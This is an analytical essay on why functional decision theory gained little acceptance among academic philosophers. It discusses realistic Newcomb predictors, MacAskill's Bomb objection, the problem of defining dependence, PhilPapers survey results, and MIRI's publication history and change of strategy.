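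### Newcomb's problem with an ordinary predictor

Neal is a statistician at the University of Toronto, and his main subject is Newcomb's problem itself. Arif Ahmed had called the problem "science-fictional" and said no real person would ever face it. José Luis Bermúdez had challenged those who take it seriously to describe a case in full, including how a rational person could come to believe the predictor is reliable. Neal answers by describing a predictor who needs no unusual technology.

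This predictor examines each participant briefly and sorts people into categories, using facts such as their age or their grades in past courses. Data on earlier participants show what share of each category takes one box. Let *qᵢ* be that share in category *i*, *wᵢ* the category's share of all participants, and *pᵢ* the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for someone in it. The predictor's accuracy is then

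R₁ = Σᵢ pᵢqᵢwᵢ / Σᵢ qᵢwᵢ

for people who take one box, and

R₂ = Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − qᵢ)wᵢ / Σᵢ (1 − qᵢ)wᵢ

for people who take both. Neal has the predictor choose the *pᵢ* so that the two are equal.

Suppose there are two equally large categories of people. In the first, 70% take one box, and in the second, 30% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the first category and two-boxing for everyone in the second, so it is right about 70% of one-boxers and 70% of two-boxers. Under EDT, taking one box is worth $700,000 and taking both is worth $301,000. EDT recommends taking one box whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%, so a realistic predictor is good enough to make EDT and CDT disagree.

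Neal thinks people in this situation should take both boxes. In the example, everyone in the first category finds $1,000,000 in the opaque box, and everyone in the second finds it empty. Within each category, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. One-boxers are richer on average only because most of them are in the first category.

Neal tries to make this conclusion easier to accept by starting with simpler problems. The first is the usual smoking lesion, which affects the desire to smoke, and the second is a lesion that affects which decision rule a person uses. The third is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, where the predictor makes a single forecast for everyone, and the fourth is the standard Newcomb problem. He claims that CDT gives the right advice in all four, and asks anyone who disagrees to say where in the series it goes wrong.

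Neal expects an FDT agent to agree with CDT about both lesions. Changing the output of her decision function wouldn't change whether she has a lesion, and it doesn't matter to her whether other people use the same function. So FDT and CDT could disagree only when a predictor is involved.

### A dilemma for FDT

Neal isn't sure what FDT recommends when the predictor uses categories, but he sees a problem either way. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor reasons about an accurate model of the agent, but a predictor who only looks up a category has no such model. If FDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, its followers do as badly as CDT agents, and FDT loses one of its main claimed advantages, that it "works where CDT and EDT fail". If asking two-boxers why they aren't rich is a good objection to CDT, it would then be an equally good objection to FDT.

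Levinstein and Soares had already accepted this side of the dilemma for a predictor who looks only at eye colour. They could add that one-boxers' greater wealth in that case doesn't result from their choice. This defence is reasonable, but causal decision theorists have long said much the same about the original Newcomb's problem. Once FDT's defenders use it too, they can't simply compare average winnings. They need a neutral standard for deciding which differences in wealth result from an agent's decision, and Schwarz thought nobody had one.

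FDT might instead recommend taking one box. The predictor's forecasts depend on what earlier participants did, and some of those participants may have used the same decision function as the agent. When she imagines that function giving a different output, she might have to imagine that they chose differently too, which would change the records for her category. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical" and doesn't pursue it.

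It is less far-fetched for FDT than he suggests, because an agent using FDT should consider everyone whose behaviour depends on her decision function, even people in the past. Schwarz's Procreation case relies on this. Her choice depends on how many of the earlier participants used FDT. If none did, their choices would have been the same whatever FDT's output was, and she should take both boxes. But suppose that a tenth of the people in her category used it, that the rest were evenly split, and that the predictor follows the majority. FDT's output then decides the forecast for the whole category. She should take one box whenever the probability that FDT's output decides the forecast is above 0.1%, since a 0.1% chance of gaining $1,000,000 is worth the $1,000 she gives up.

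FDT's advice about a realistic Newcomb's problem could therefore change as the theory became more popular. This is odd but not contradictory. A greater difficulty is that few people follow any decision theory exactly. To estimate the probability, an agent would need to know how similar someone's reasoning must be to count as the same function, and Levinstein and Soares left that question to later work.

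### Voting

Neal compares the impersonal Newcomb problem to voting in a large election. In his example, a policy passes only if more than half of all eligible people vote for it. A selfish supporter has almost no chance of tipping the result, and voting takes some of her time. If she follows EDT, she may vote anyway, because her vote is evidence that people like her are voting too. Under CDT, she should stay at home. Neal agrees, although he notes that people who care about the benefit to others can have a good causal reason to vote.

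He then gives an example where EDT's reasoning looks much stranger. A tolerant, conscientious voter supports the liberal candidate, but most conscientious people are conservative. She thinks her decision to vote would be evidence that other conscientious people will vote, but not evidence about whether anyone else will. Voting would therefore be bad news for her candidate, so under EDT she should stay at home even if voting is free.

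This example bears on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT agents can form successful voting coalitions, though Neal doesn't apply it to FDT. An FDT agent would ask how many people decide by the same procedure and whether together they could change the result. She wouldn't stay home just because she shares a personality trait with her opponents.

But some of those people may support the other candidate. When she supposes that her procedure outputs "vote" given a preference for the liberal, should she also suppose that it outputs "vote" given a preference for the conservative? If so, she must also count additional votes for the conservative. If not, she needs a reason for changing one output while keeping a closely related one fixed. Schwarz had asked the same question about Newcomb's problem and Blackmail, and FDT's formula doesn't specify an answer.

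### Predictors who simulate people

A predictor who uses categories will make many mistakes. Neal argues that almost perfect prediction would require a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts, which may never be possible. He assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which a process that works like a person's mind has experiences like that person's. The simulated participant would then be conscious and unable to tell that she was not the real one.

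In that situation, even CDT recommends taking one box. Suppose a participant thinks she is equally likely to be the real person or the simulation, and in either case she cares about the money the real person gets. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. On average, taking one box gains $499,500.

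Neal concludes that when a predictor is accurate enough for FDT to apply most clearly, that accuracy also makes FDT superfluous. He allows that a predictor might do more than look up categories without creating a conscious being, but he thinks we understand consciousness too poorly to say.

Middle ground is easier to find for computer programs. FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it doesn't need to run the other program, and nobody would suppose that a proof about a few lines of code creates a second conscious player. A CDT agent whose code had already been read in this way would have no reason to wonder whether she was the simulation, so she would defect, while FDT could still recommend cooperating. Neal deliberately limits the standard Newcomb's problem to human participants, and nobody knows whether one could predict a person's choices in a similar way.

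His argument also requires participants to be really unsure who they are. Schwarz had no such doubt when a reader suggested that the victim of blackmail might be hypothetical. An FDT agent can be just as sure that she is real and still take one box, because she considers what the predictor's model of her would do. In practice, the two theories may agree about most cases involving conscious simulations, but for different reasons, and only CDT's advice depends on a controversial view of the mind.

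### Can anyone predict an undecided agent?

Neal also has doubts about cases where a CDT agent keeps changing her mind, which Levinstein and Soares rely on. He examines Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem. An opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In Ahmed's version, the other box, which is transparent, is empty. After choosing, but before looking inside the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75, and if she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25.

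A CDT agent who plans both steps in advance has two serious options. Taking one box and betting that the predictor was wrong gives her $75 for certain. Taking both boxes and making the same bet gives her $175 if the predictor expected her to take one, but costs her $25 if it expected her to take both. When she leans towards one box, she thinks the predictor probably expected that, so the second plan looks better, but the first looks better when she leans towards both.

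To show how this would work, Neal imagines a display of her current choice, a button that changes it, and a timer that will stop at a moment she can't foresee. She keeps pressing the button, and her final choice depends on exactly when she last pressed it. Thoughts about dinner or an uncomfortable chair could affect that timing. Neal concludes that even 80% accuracy would require simulating the whole person, so an ordinary predictor couldn't create this problem. He suggests, but doesn't claim to prove, that the same may be true of the seller who takes money from CDT agents by predicting which box they will buy.

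Death in Damascus involves a similar back-and-forth, and Levinstein and Soares stipulate that Death can foresee how it ends. If Neal is right, no ordinary predictor could do this, and a realistic Death would give CDT agents a fair chance of escaping. Neal's argument reduces the practical importance of the losses that Levinstein and Soares attribute to CDT, though they can reply that a general theory of rational choice should also cover imaginary cases. His argument doesn't affect Newcomb's problem in the same way, because a CDT agent there has no reason to keep changing her mind.

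### A draft encyclopedia article

By June 2025, someone had written a draft Wikipedia article on FDT. Its references include the 2017 preprint and a *Wired* story about the Zizians, a fringe group that authorities have linked to several killings.

Wikipedia keeps drafts separate from its published articles, and it normally expects a subject to have substantial coverage in reliable, independent sources. The theory's developers wrote the preprint, so it isn't independent, and a magazine story about a violent group isn't an academic assessment of a decision theory.

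## Why did uptake among philosophers stay limited?

FDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and most specialists in decision theory think that is a mistake. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers about the problem in the 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers Surveys. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* covers everyone who answered in 2020, while *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong contributor's analysis, separates the answers by field.

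| Group (2020) | Number answering | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| Philosophers of computing and information | 18 | 22% | 50% |

Another 714 philosophers skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough to answer. The survey didn't ask about FDT, so it can't show how many people accept it. It does suggest a rough upper limit among decision theorists, since about ten of the 48 favoured one box, as FDT recommends, and some of those ten presumably follow EDT.

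Specialists are unusual in leaning towards two-boxing. Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected every poll they could find, and *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* reports that groups other than professional philosophers mostly leaned towards one box. Specialists may differ because they learn that the arguments for two-boxing are better, or because people who already find two-boxing natural are more likely to enter the field. The polls can't show which explanation is right.

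The LessWrong analysis gives some evidence against the suggestion, made by some people, that the disagreement is about personal identity, with one-boxers identifying with their algorithm and two-boxers with their body. Of 18 decision theorists who answered a question about personal identity, 67% favoured a psychological view, compared with 44% of philosophers generally, yet decision theorists tend to two-box.

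### Advice that seems plainly wrong

MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* in 2019, after Carl Shulman suggested that he quickly try to understand why many rationalists took FDT seriously when academic decision theorists did not. His best-known objection is a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and Right is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation showed the agent taking Right. The predictor left a note saying that it did. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again. FDT recommends Left, because if her decision procedure's output were "Left", there would almost certainly be no bomb and she would save $100.

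MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain what each option will give her should take the one that gives her the most. FDT violates this principle in his Bomb case, where an agent must either take a box with a bomb that she knows will kill her or pay $100 to take an empty box. CDT and EDT agents pay the $100, but FDT tells the agent to take the box with the bomb. He finds this advice much harder to believe than the worst advice CDT or EDT gives.

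FDT's defenders evaluate the policy instead. Taking Right costs $100 every time, while taking Left is free but kills the agent once in a trillion trillion cases. Left is therefore better unless she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion, and people often accept far greater risks of death to save $100. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher who had commented on a draft, replied under the post that taking Left is optimal given the probabilities that define the problem. He thought nobody should pose a decision problem without specifying how agents come to be in it, because that process determines how often each outcome occurs.

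MacAskill argued that it is absurd to judge choices by an agent's initial probabilities. In his example, an agent initially thinks she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tastes both and discovers the opposite. By her initial beliefs, avocado is still the better choice. Demski replied that the best policy by those beliefs is to eat whichever she turns out to like. This reply is correct, but it doesn't help in Bomb, where the policy that looks best beforehand requires a different act from the one that looks best afterwards.

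Another reader of the post noticed that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees no bomb, the real agent can follow the policy "take Left, unless there is a bomb in it". The predictor then expects the real agent to take Left, so a bomb can be there only if the predictor has made a mistake, in which case the agent safely takes Right. The reader was discussing UDT but presumed the same was true of FDT. The case works as MacAskill intended only if the predictor forecasts what the agent will do on seeing a bomb, and his objection still holds once this is specified.

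There is good evidence that such verdicts put philosophers off. Schwarz called FDT's advice in several cases "insane". Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, notes that Frank Arntzenius had already applied the same word to people who take one box when they can see the money in both. Arntzenius did so in 2008, before Yudkowsky made TDT public.

Greene also discusses theories by David Gauthier, Edward McClennen and Christopher Meacham, which, like FDT, tie rationality closely to how well an agent does. These three were academics who published in the usual places, yet Greene says many theorists view this whole family of theories "with deep suspicion". If philosophers resist similar ideas from their own colleagues, then MIRI's outsider status and writing style can't fully explain the resistance to FDT.

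However, FDT's unpopular verdicts are a better explanation of why few philosophers accept it than of why few discuss it. A theory with shocking consequences can be a good target for papers. Philosophers have written for decades about cases where CDT gives advice that many people find absurd, such as refusing to pay $1 for a coin that would give an even chance of escaping Death. Parfit and others criticized Gauthier's theory in detail.

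### The missing account of dependence

MacAskill also called FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note", after considering how real predictors might work. A predictor might know only where the agent comes from, and that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. On the most natural reading, FDT would treat the link between origin and choice as a mere correlation and recommend two boxes, as Levinstein and Soares accept for a predictor who looks only at eye colour. A predictor only has to do better than chance to create a Newcomb problem, so MacAskill thought FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of the case that was supposed to motivate it.

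Demski suggested that defenders of FDT could accept this. MacAskill replied that the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because the intuition in favour of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares could also say that the forecast depends on the agent's decision in their special sense of "depends", but nobody can check that claim without a definition of that sense.

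MacAskill then asked where the line between a correlation and a prediction would fall. In his example, a brain process makes people take one box and also, through some mechanism, causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. If the mechanism includes a person who looks at the brain process and puts the money in, she is making a prediction, so FDT presumably recommends taking one box. One can construct intermediate cases in which she understands less and less of what she is doing. At some point a tiny change must reverse FDT's advice, which he found very implausible.

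His last technical objection concerns what it means for two things to run the same algorithm. Suppose a foreign calculator is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and vice versa. The two calculators compute different things if the minus sign means the same in both countries, but the same thing if the foreign sign marks positive numbers. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which description is right. Most philosophical accounts of computation also allow one physical process to run many algorithms at once. Some part of the American economy might happen to have the same structure as an FDT agent's reasoning, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her decision.

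In 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued that the obvious repairs to FDT fail. The first has an agent ask how rich she would expect to be on learning that her algorithm outputs "one box". But if a gene makes people two-box and the predictor looks only at the gene, learning this would be good evidence about her genes, so she would take one box for the same reason that a simple EDT agent refuses to smoke. The second repair considers only how her output bears on other algorithms, so lesions and genes don't count. But suppose that in the smoking case an algorithm scans people for the lesion, damages the health of those who have it, and makes them likelier to smoke. Refraining would again look like a way to stay healthy. The blogger concluded that FDT needs a measure of dependence between algorithms that isn't just a correlation between their outputs, and saw no prospect of one.

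Some of these objections have reasonable answers. One reader of the essay said that the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels, and recommended David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation. Another reader, on LessWrong, proposed a practical test, under which two systems are related in the way FDT requires if working out one's output helps you work out the other's. Translating a program into a notation that swaps capital and small letters, or swapping the signs on a calculator, wouldn't affect this test. The test answers the objection about the foreign calculator, but it is less clear that it answers the one about the gene, since learning your own output may help you work out a forecast in that case too.

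A more ambitious reply is that CDT has the same problem. Another LessWrong reader pointed out that Pearl's definitions of causation are ultimately rather circular, because they rely on interventions, which are themselves a causal notion. Someone else asked whether there is any fact about which possible world is closest to ours, as David Lewis's version of CDT requires. These are real difficulties, and they show that a decision theory can be worth using before anyone has worked out its foundations. But people can find out what causes what without a philosophical account of causation. A researcher can test whether a drug works by giving it to a random half of her patients. Nobody has an equivalent method for finding out which forecasts depend on an agent's decision function, except in examples where the author stipulates the answer.

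The philosopher Hilary Greaves similarly said in an interview that nobody had written up these theories as rigorously as CDT and EDT, so she couldn't tell whether they were a genuine competitor or some intriguing ideas that might lead to one. Demski agreed that FDT was vague but said this was partly intentional, since MIRI meant it as an umbrella term for several theories. He thought UDT was clearer, since it doesn't require impossible suppositions for a single player in a game with a known structure. That case would include Bomb, but not uncertainty about logic or games with several players.

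*The Journal of Philosophy* accepted an article that openly admitted the gap in FDT's account of dependence, so incompleteness alone doesn't keep a theory out of the literature. The gap could even have attracted people who wanted to fill it. MacAskill's conclusion suggests why it didn't. He thought someone might solve the problems about dependence with major work, but he saw little reason to try because every version of FDT would still violate Guaranteed Payoffs. Philosophers who reject FDT's verdicts have no motive to supply the missing theory, and without it they have less reason to reconsider those verdicts.

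### Two questions about rationality

Another explanation is that MIRI and academic philosophers are working on different questions. In ethics, a "criterion of rightness" states what makes an act right, while a "decision procedure" is a method people should use when deciding. MacAskill introduces the distinction with chess. A player wins by checkmating her opponent, but she will do badly if she thinks only about checkmate, so she needs rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian can believe that the right act is always the one that produces the most wellbeing and still advise people never to calculate it, because they will do more good by keeping promises and telling the truth.

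CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts. MacAskill thought Yudkowsky and Soares mostly praised FDT as a procedure, for how well its followers do over their lives. In that case FDT is "not playing the same game" as its rivals, and a paper that compares them as competitors is misconceived. He also thought FDT would do badly as a procedure. If his child might have a gene for cancer, he would hope she followed EDT, since people who follow EDT are less likely to have the gene. No brain could constantly do the calculations that any of these theories requires, so the best procedure for a real person would be a collection of shortcuts.

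MacAskill proposed an alternative, global causal decision theory, which uses causal expected utility to evaluate acts, characters, rules and anything else. On this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma may be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. Being that sort of person is beneficial if others can recognise it, or if one will meet them again. He thought this preserved what was attractive about FDT without its strange verdicts.

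Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind FairBot, thought that much of the disagreement was about what decision theory is for and how to use words like "right". In his view, most causal decision theorists would agree that if they could stop being people who always do the "right" thing, they should. He also considered updateless theories clearly more suitable than causal or evidential decision theory for building AI. If he was right about the disagreement, the two sides might agree on nearly every practical question.

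Buck Shlegeris, who then worked at MIRI, passed on Christiano's view when he took questions from the public in November 2019. One participant in the discussion was sympathetic to CDT but didn't want anyone to build an AI system that always did what CDT recommends, and knew a few other people who held both views. They thought that such a system would do badly, but they took this as a reason to build something else rather than to think that CDT is false.

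Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, rejected this compromise. He argued that what makes a decision good doesn't depend on whether a brain or a computer makes it, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. He said MIRI was chiefly interested in the criterion for a good decision, and that the theory was called "functional" partly because it is about which outputs are right, whatever steps produce them. He also objected that CDT agents would not choose to remain CDT agents. Soares and Fallenstein had shown that such an agent, after rewriting herself, would still ignore predictions made before the change, and Bensinger saw no principled reason for that cut-off.

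The participant who favoured CDT replied that many people think utilitarianism tells us not to follow utilitarianism, yet few philosophers regard this as a decisive objection. The participant considered it a more serious fault for a theory to recommend acts that will definitely make things worse, as FDT does in Bomb, and thought this was probably the main reason philosophers find FDT implausible. The participant had no further argument for ranking the two faults in this order.

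Bensinger thought MIRI's work belonged to the approach Greene calls "success-first". Greene compares a decision theorist to a pharmaceutical researcher who tests which treatments work. In every experiment, the researcher varies one thing and observes the effect. If we vary the act in Newcomb's problem and hold fixed everything it doesn't cause, including the prediction, two-boxing does better. If we vary the theory people follow and let the predictor respond, one-boxing does better. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene thinks the dispute is about what to vary, not how to define expected utility. A review of *Newcomb's Problem*, the book that contains his chapter, confirms that varying people's dispositions leads to one-boxing even when both boxes are transparent.

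Greene borrows part of his justification from the economist Thomas Schelling. In Schelling's example, two people in separate rooms each name "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if their answers match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either answer, and choosing at random wins half the time. In practice most people say "heads", so they win more often. Schelling concluded that a rule that reliably works is rational because it works, even if no one can derive it from axioms.

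Yudkowsky started from a very similar idea. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, which he wrote before making TDT public, he said that "Rational agents should WIN". He proposed looking first at which agents leave with the most money and working out from that what is reasonable. He also held that people shouldn't claim to be more rational than someone whose choice they envy. James Joyce had already answered this, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes, by arguing that a two-boxer can wish she were the type of person who gets offered $1,000,000 without thinking that she should turn down $1,000 now.

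These texts make it hard to say that MIRI was only asking what to build, because Yudkowsky was making a claim about rationality that contradicts what most decision theorists believe. Still, MacAskill had a point about the main paper, which praises FDT agents by several standards that can conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes compare average results in a repeated problem, sometimes the results an agent should expect, and sometimes her results in worlds where she observed something else. Readers need to know which standard is meant to understand what the paper claims to have shown.

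Greene's approach doesn't resolve the conflict either. Greene says the largest obstacle is that rational choice depends on what an agent believes, and nobody can run an experiment on a set of beliefs. He proposes describing a situation in which the agent's beliefs are accurate, then working out how well each theory does there. In Bomb, someone must decide whether the experiment begins before the predictor fills the boxes or after the agent has read the note. FDT agents do better in the first experiment and burn to death in the second. Demski would choose the first and MacAskill the second.

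In July 2026, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum proposed giving the disputed subject its own name, "commitment theory". Everyone agrees that a person who could bind herself in advance to refuse blackmail should do so. She could therefore make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. She would then do almost exactly what FDT recommends. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how we should make our future selves depart from those choices. In Bomb, she would take Left because she was loyal to her earlier self, and she could admit that the choice was irrational.

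This is an attractive compromise, because causal decision theorists can accept most of it. But it gives up the claim that Bensinger wanted to defend, and the forum contributor doesn't prefer it to the original theory. A causal decision theorist also has no reason to extend the commitment to predictions made before it, and Bensinger complained about this cut-off. The contributor replies that hardly anyone can have predicted our earlier selves accurately enough for this to matter. That may be true, but the agreement then depends on a fact about the world. The proposal also leaves open how to reason about agents who are similar to us but not identical, which is the part of FDT that most needs work.

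The best explanation for why some philosophers ignore FDT without being hostile to it is that they and MIRI ask different questions. Someone who wants to know what makes an act rational may grant everything MIRI says about designing AI and see no need to cite it. This doesn't explain philosophers like MacAskill and Schwarz, who considered FDT as an answer to their own question and rejected it.

### How MIRI presented the theory

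Wei Dai, who invented UDT, says in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that MIRI perhaps "mispositioned" FDT as a clear advance, and that academic philosophers might have been more interested in a set of new problems. Dai isn't sure that UDT is on the right track.

One problem on Dai's list concerns selfishness. Suppose you are about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one scoop of ice cream for itself and two scoops for the other. Before the copying, you want the chooser to pick the two scoops, since you are equally likely to be either copy. Once you learn that you are the chooser, you want the one scoop. UDT avoids this conflict by assuming that agents don't care about themselves in particular, but people do. Another problem is that UDT assumes an agent has access to her own source code, so she can reason mathematically about who else will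 decide as she does. Humans don't have access to theirs, and it is unclear how they should reason about such correlations. A third problem is that agents who can predict one another may each have a reason to commit first, before thinking carefully about what to commit to.

The two papers give Dai's view some support, since the successful one offered a new puzzle and only a sketch of a theory. But several of Dai's problems mainly trouble people who already take UDT seriously. A causal decision theorist could read the same list as reasons to reject UDT. The problem about copies, however, can interest anyone who thinks about personal identity.

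Schwarz wrote in October 2022 that, "anecdotally", another reason for FDT's lack of success in academic philosophy was "the hubris with which it is usually defended". He was replying to James, the reader who claimed that FDT passes every test and who had called Schwarz's supposed technical errors "very concerning". Schwarz said that philosophers like discussions in which both sides take each other seriously, and don't like it when people call them stupid and misread their arguments.

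The LessWrong contributor who analysed the PhilPapers data called decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" about Newcomb's problem and ranked other fields by how much better they did. Shlegeris said in 2019 that philosophers were often ineffective at answering the philosophical questions he cared about. Both remarks come from informal online writing, and Schwarz was responding to a reader who doesn't appear to have spoken for MIRI. Shlegeris was also humbler than his remark suggests, since he found it tricky to disagree with the obvious experts and guessed that Schwarz's complaints about neglected literature were completely legitimate.

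Critics of FDT haven't always been polite either. Bentham's Bulldog called the theory "devoid of genuine content", and one reader objected that the essay lacked any sense that FDT might contain interesting ideas. MacAskill, by contrast, asked readers to take his critique as a sign of respect. Tone may have discouraged some philosophers from joining the discussion, but it doesn't explain the views of those who did very well. Their objections are about Bomb, blackmail and impossible suppositions, and would apply equally to a modestly worded defence of FDT.

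Bensinger conceded more than most of the theory's defenders. He thought the main paper related FDT to earlier work poorly because AI researchers wrote it, and that MIRI wasn't very good at talking to philosophers. He wished MIRI had put more effort into doing so, but said it had too many competing priorities.

### Few attempts

Those priorities left little time for journals. Yudkowsky doubted that writing up his theory was the best use of his time, and said in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that he would do it only if someone would accept it as a PhD thesis. In a note he added to the post in 2015, he named an undergraduate honours thesis by Daniel Hintze and the paper by Soares and Fallenstein as the best up-to-date discussions.

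Only two papers defending FDT are publicly known to have been submitted to philosophy journals, the rejected one and "Cheating Death in Damascus", which was accepted. One acceptance in two is a very high rate for journals that reject more than 95% of submissions, but authors don't usually announce rejections, so there may have been more of them. The series of papers that Levinstein and Soares promised has not appeared.

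MIRI then changed direction, saying in its January 2024 strategy update that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the first since July 2022, called this a "major shift in focus". MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving AI alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt the development of the most advanced systems. The objective of its communications strategy from the same year was to persuade the major powers to shut that development down worldwide. An institute with this aim has little reason to spend years revising papers on Newcomb's problem. Dai had also mostly stopped working on decision theory by then.

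The small number of attempts is a good explanation for the small number of publications. Philosophers had few papers to respond to in journals, and a new theory usually needs several people who will keep defending and revising it. MIRI's change of direction explains less, since it came more than six years after the main preprint and almost four years after the journal article, and other people could have taken up the work. Topper tried to develop the theory in an economics preprint, but few others did so in academic form, and it is still unclear why so few wanted to.

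### Did philosophers exclude outsiders?

Schwarz denied that the main paper's rejection had anything to do with its authors being outsiders or with "obscure standards of academic philosophy". He is one referee and can't speak for every editor, but the acceptance of "Cheating Death in Damascus", which Soares co-wrote, supports his view. Gauthier and Meacham's theories also met resistance even though both men worked within the profession, which counts further against the idea that MIRI's work was rejected because it came from outsiders.

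A weaker version of the explanation is more plausible. No philosophy journal is known to have published a defence of FDT by outsiders alone. Outsiders lack Levinstein's training, which is a serious obstacle even without prejudice. Someone could test the explanation by submitting a thoroughly revised version of the main paper to several journals without an academic co-author, but there is no public sign that anyone has tried.

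### Does any academic decision theorist accept FDT?

In the June 2026 essay, which has since been corrected about Levinstein, Bentham's Bulldog says that "literally zero" academic decision theorists adopt FDT. The blogger argues that people should be sceptical of a view that practically all the relevant experts reject after considering it at length. Beginners often find something like FDT attractive, and the blogger thinks its defenders need to explain why specialists don't.

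The claim may well be true, but the blogger doesn't cite a survey or explain how they checked it. The blogger recommends two critics, Schwarz and MacAskill, and MacAskill describes himself as not much of a decision theorist. The PhilPapers Survey can't settle whether the claim is true, because a one-boxer might accept EDT, FDT or neither. It also doesn't show how many decision theorists have considered FDT at length. If most have never read the papers, their failure to adopt FDT doesn't show that they considered and rejected it.

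The count also depends on how narrowly one defines FDT. Greene defends theories on which agents should take one box even when they can see the money, and he cites Soares and Fallenstein in passing. On Meacham's theory, agents should act as they would have bound themselves to act. The contributor who proposed commitment theory thinks it gives the same advice as FDT, apart from the question of impossible suppositions, but admits to not having read the academic papers in full. These views don't make Greene or Meacham a supporter of FDT, but they do show that some academic philosophers accept the kind of advice that Bentham's Bulldog considers absurd.

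A LessWrong reader replied that the blogger had defined experts too narrowly. The reader said that the most accomplished philosophers now do at least some of their work outside universities, including at leading AI companies, and that a significant share of them accept some version of FDT. The reader gave no names or numbers, so this claim has even less support than the blogger's. Another reader recommended an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about two identical deterministic agents in a prisoner's dilemma, but only as an argument that something is wrong with CDT. Someone can accept that argument and still prefer EDT, as a third reader in the discussion did.

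A survey of decision theorists inside and outside universities could answer the question fairly easily. It would have to cover whether they know FDT, whether they accept it, and what they would do in cases such as Bomb and transparent Newcomb. Apparently nobody has published such a survey.

### Criticism outside the journals

Bentham's Bulldog supports the appeal to experts with Scott Alexander's rule of thumb that mainstream experts are often wrong when they refuse to engage with an idea, but usually right when they write papers explaining why it is incorrect. Bentham's Bulldog thinks academic philosophers have done something closer to writing such papers about FDT. Yet the two critiques the essay recommends are a blog post and a forum post. MacAskill warned readers that his was sloppier than a philosophy paper should be and lacked appropriate references, and that he probably wouldn't have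 time to answer comments.

These posts contain the most detailed criticism of FDT by philosophers, and they are easy for anyone to read. But no referee checked whether MacAskill had described the theory correctly, or asked him to say what the simulated agent sees in Bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares had no journal for a formal reply. Demski hoped to write an extensive response eventually, and forum users posted defences of FDT in November 2021, February 2022 and August 2025. Much of the exchange is in comment threads, where a good answer can be hard to find, and an author can change a post after people have replied.

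The journals give a misleading picture of the debate over FDT. A philosopher who searches only the journals will find a defence of FDT in a leading one, but not MacAskill's or Schwarz's objections as they wrote them. It will also seem that almost nobody has thought about the theory since 2020, although people were still arguing about Bomb in the summer of 2026. A philosopher who wanted to write about FDT would have to cite blog posts for the main objections and persuade a referee that a debate conducted mostly on forums deserved space in a journal.
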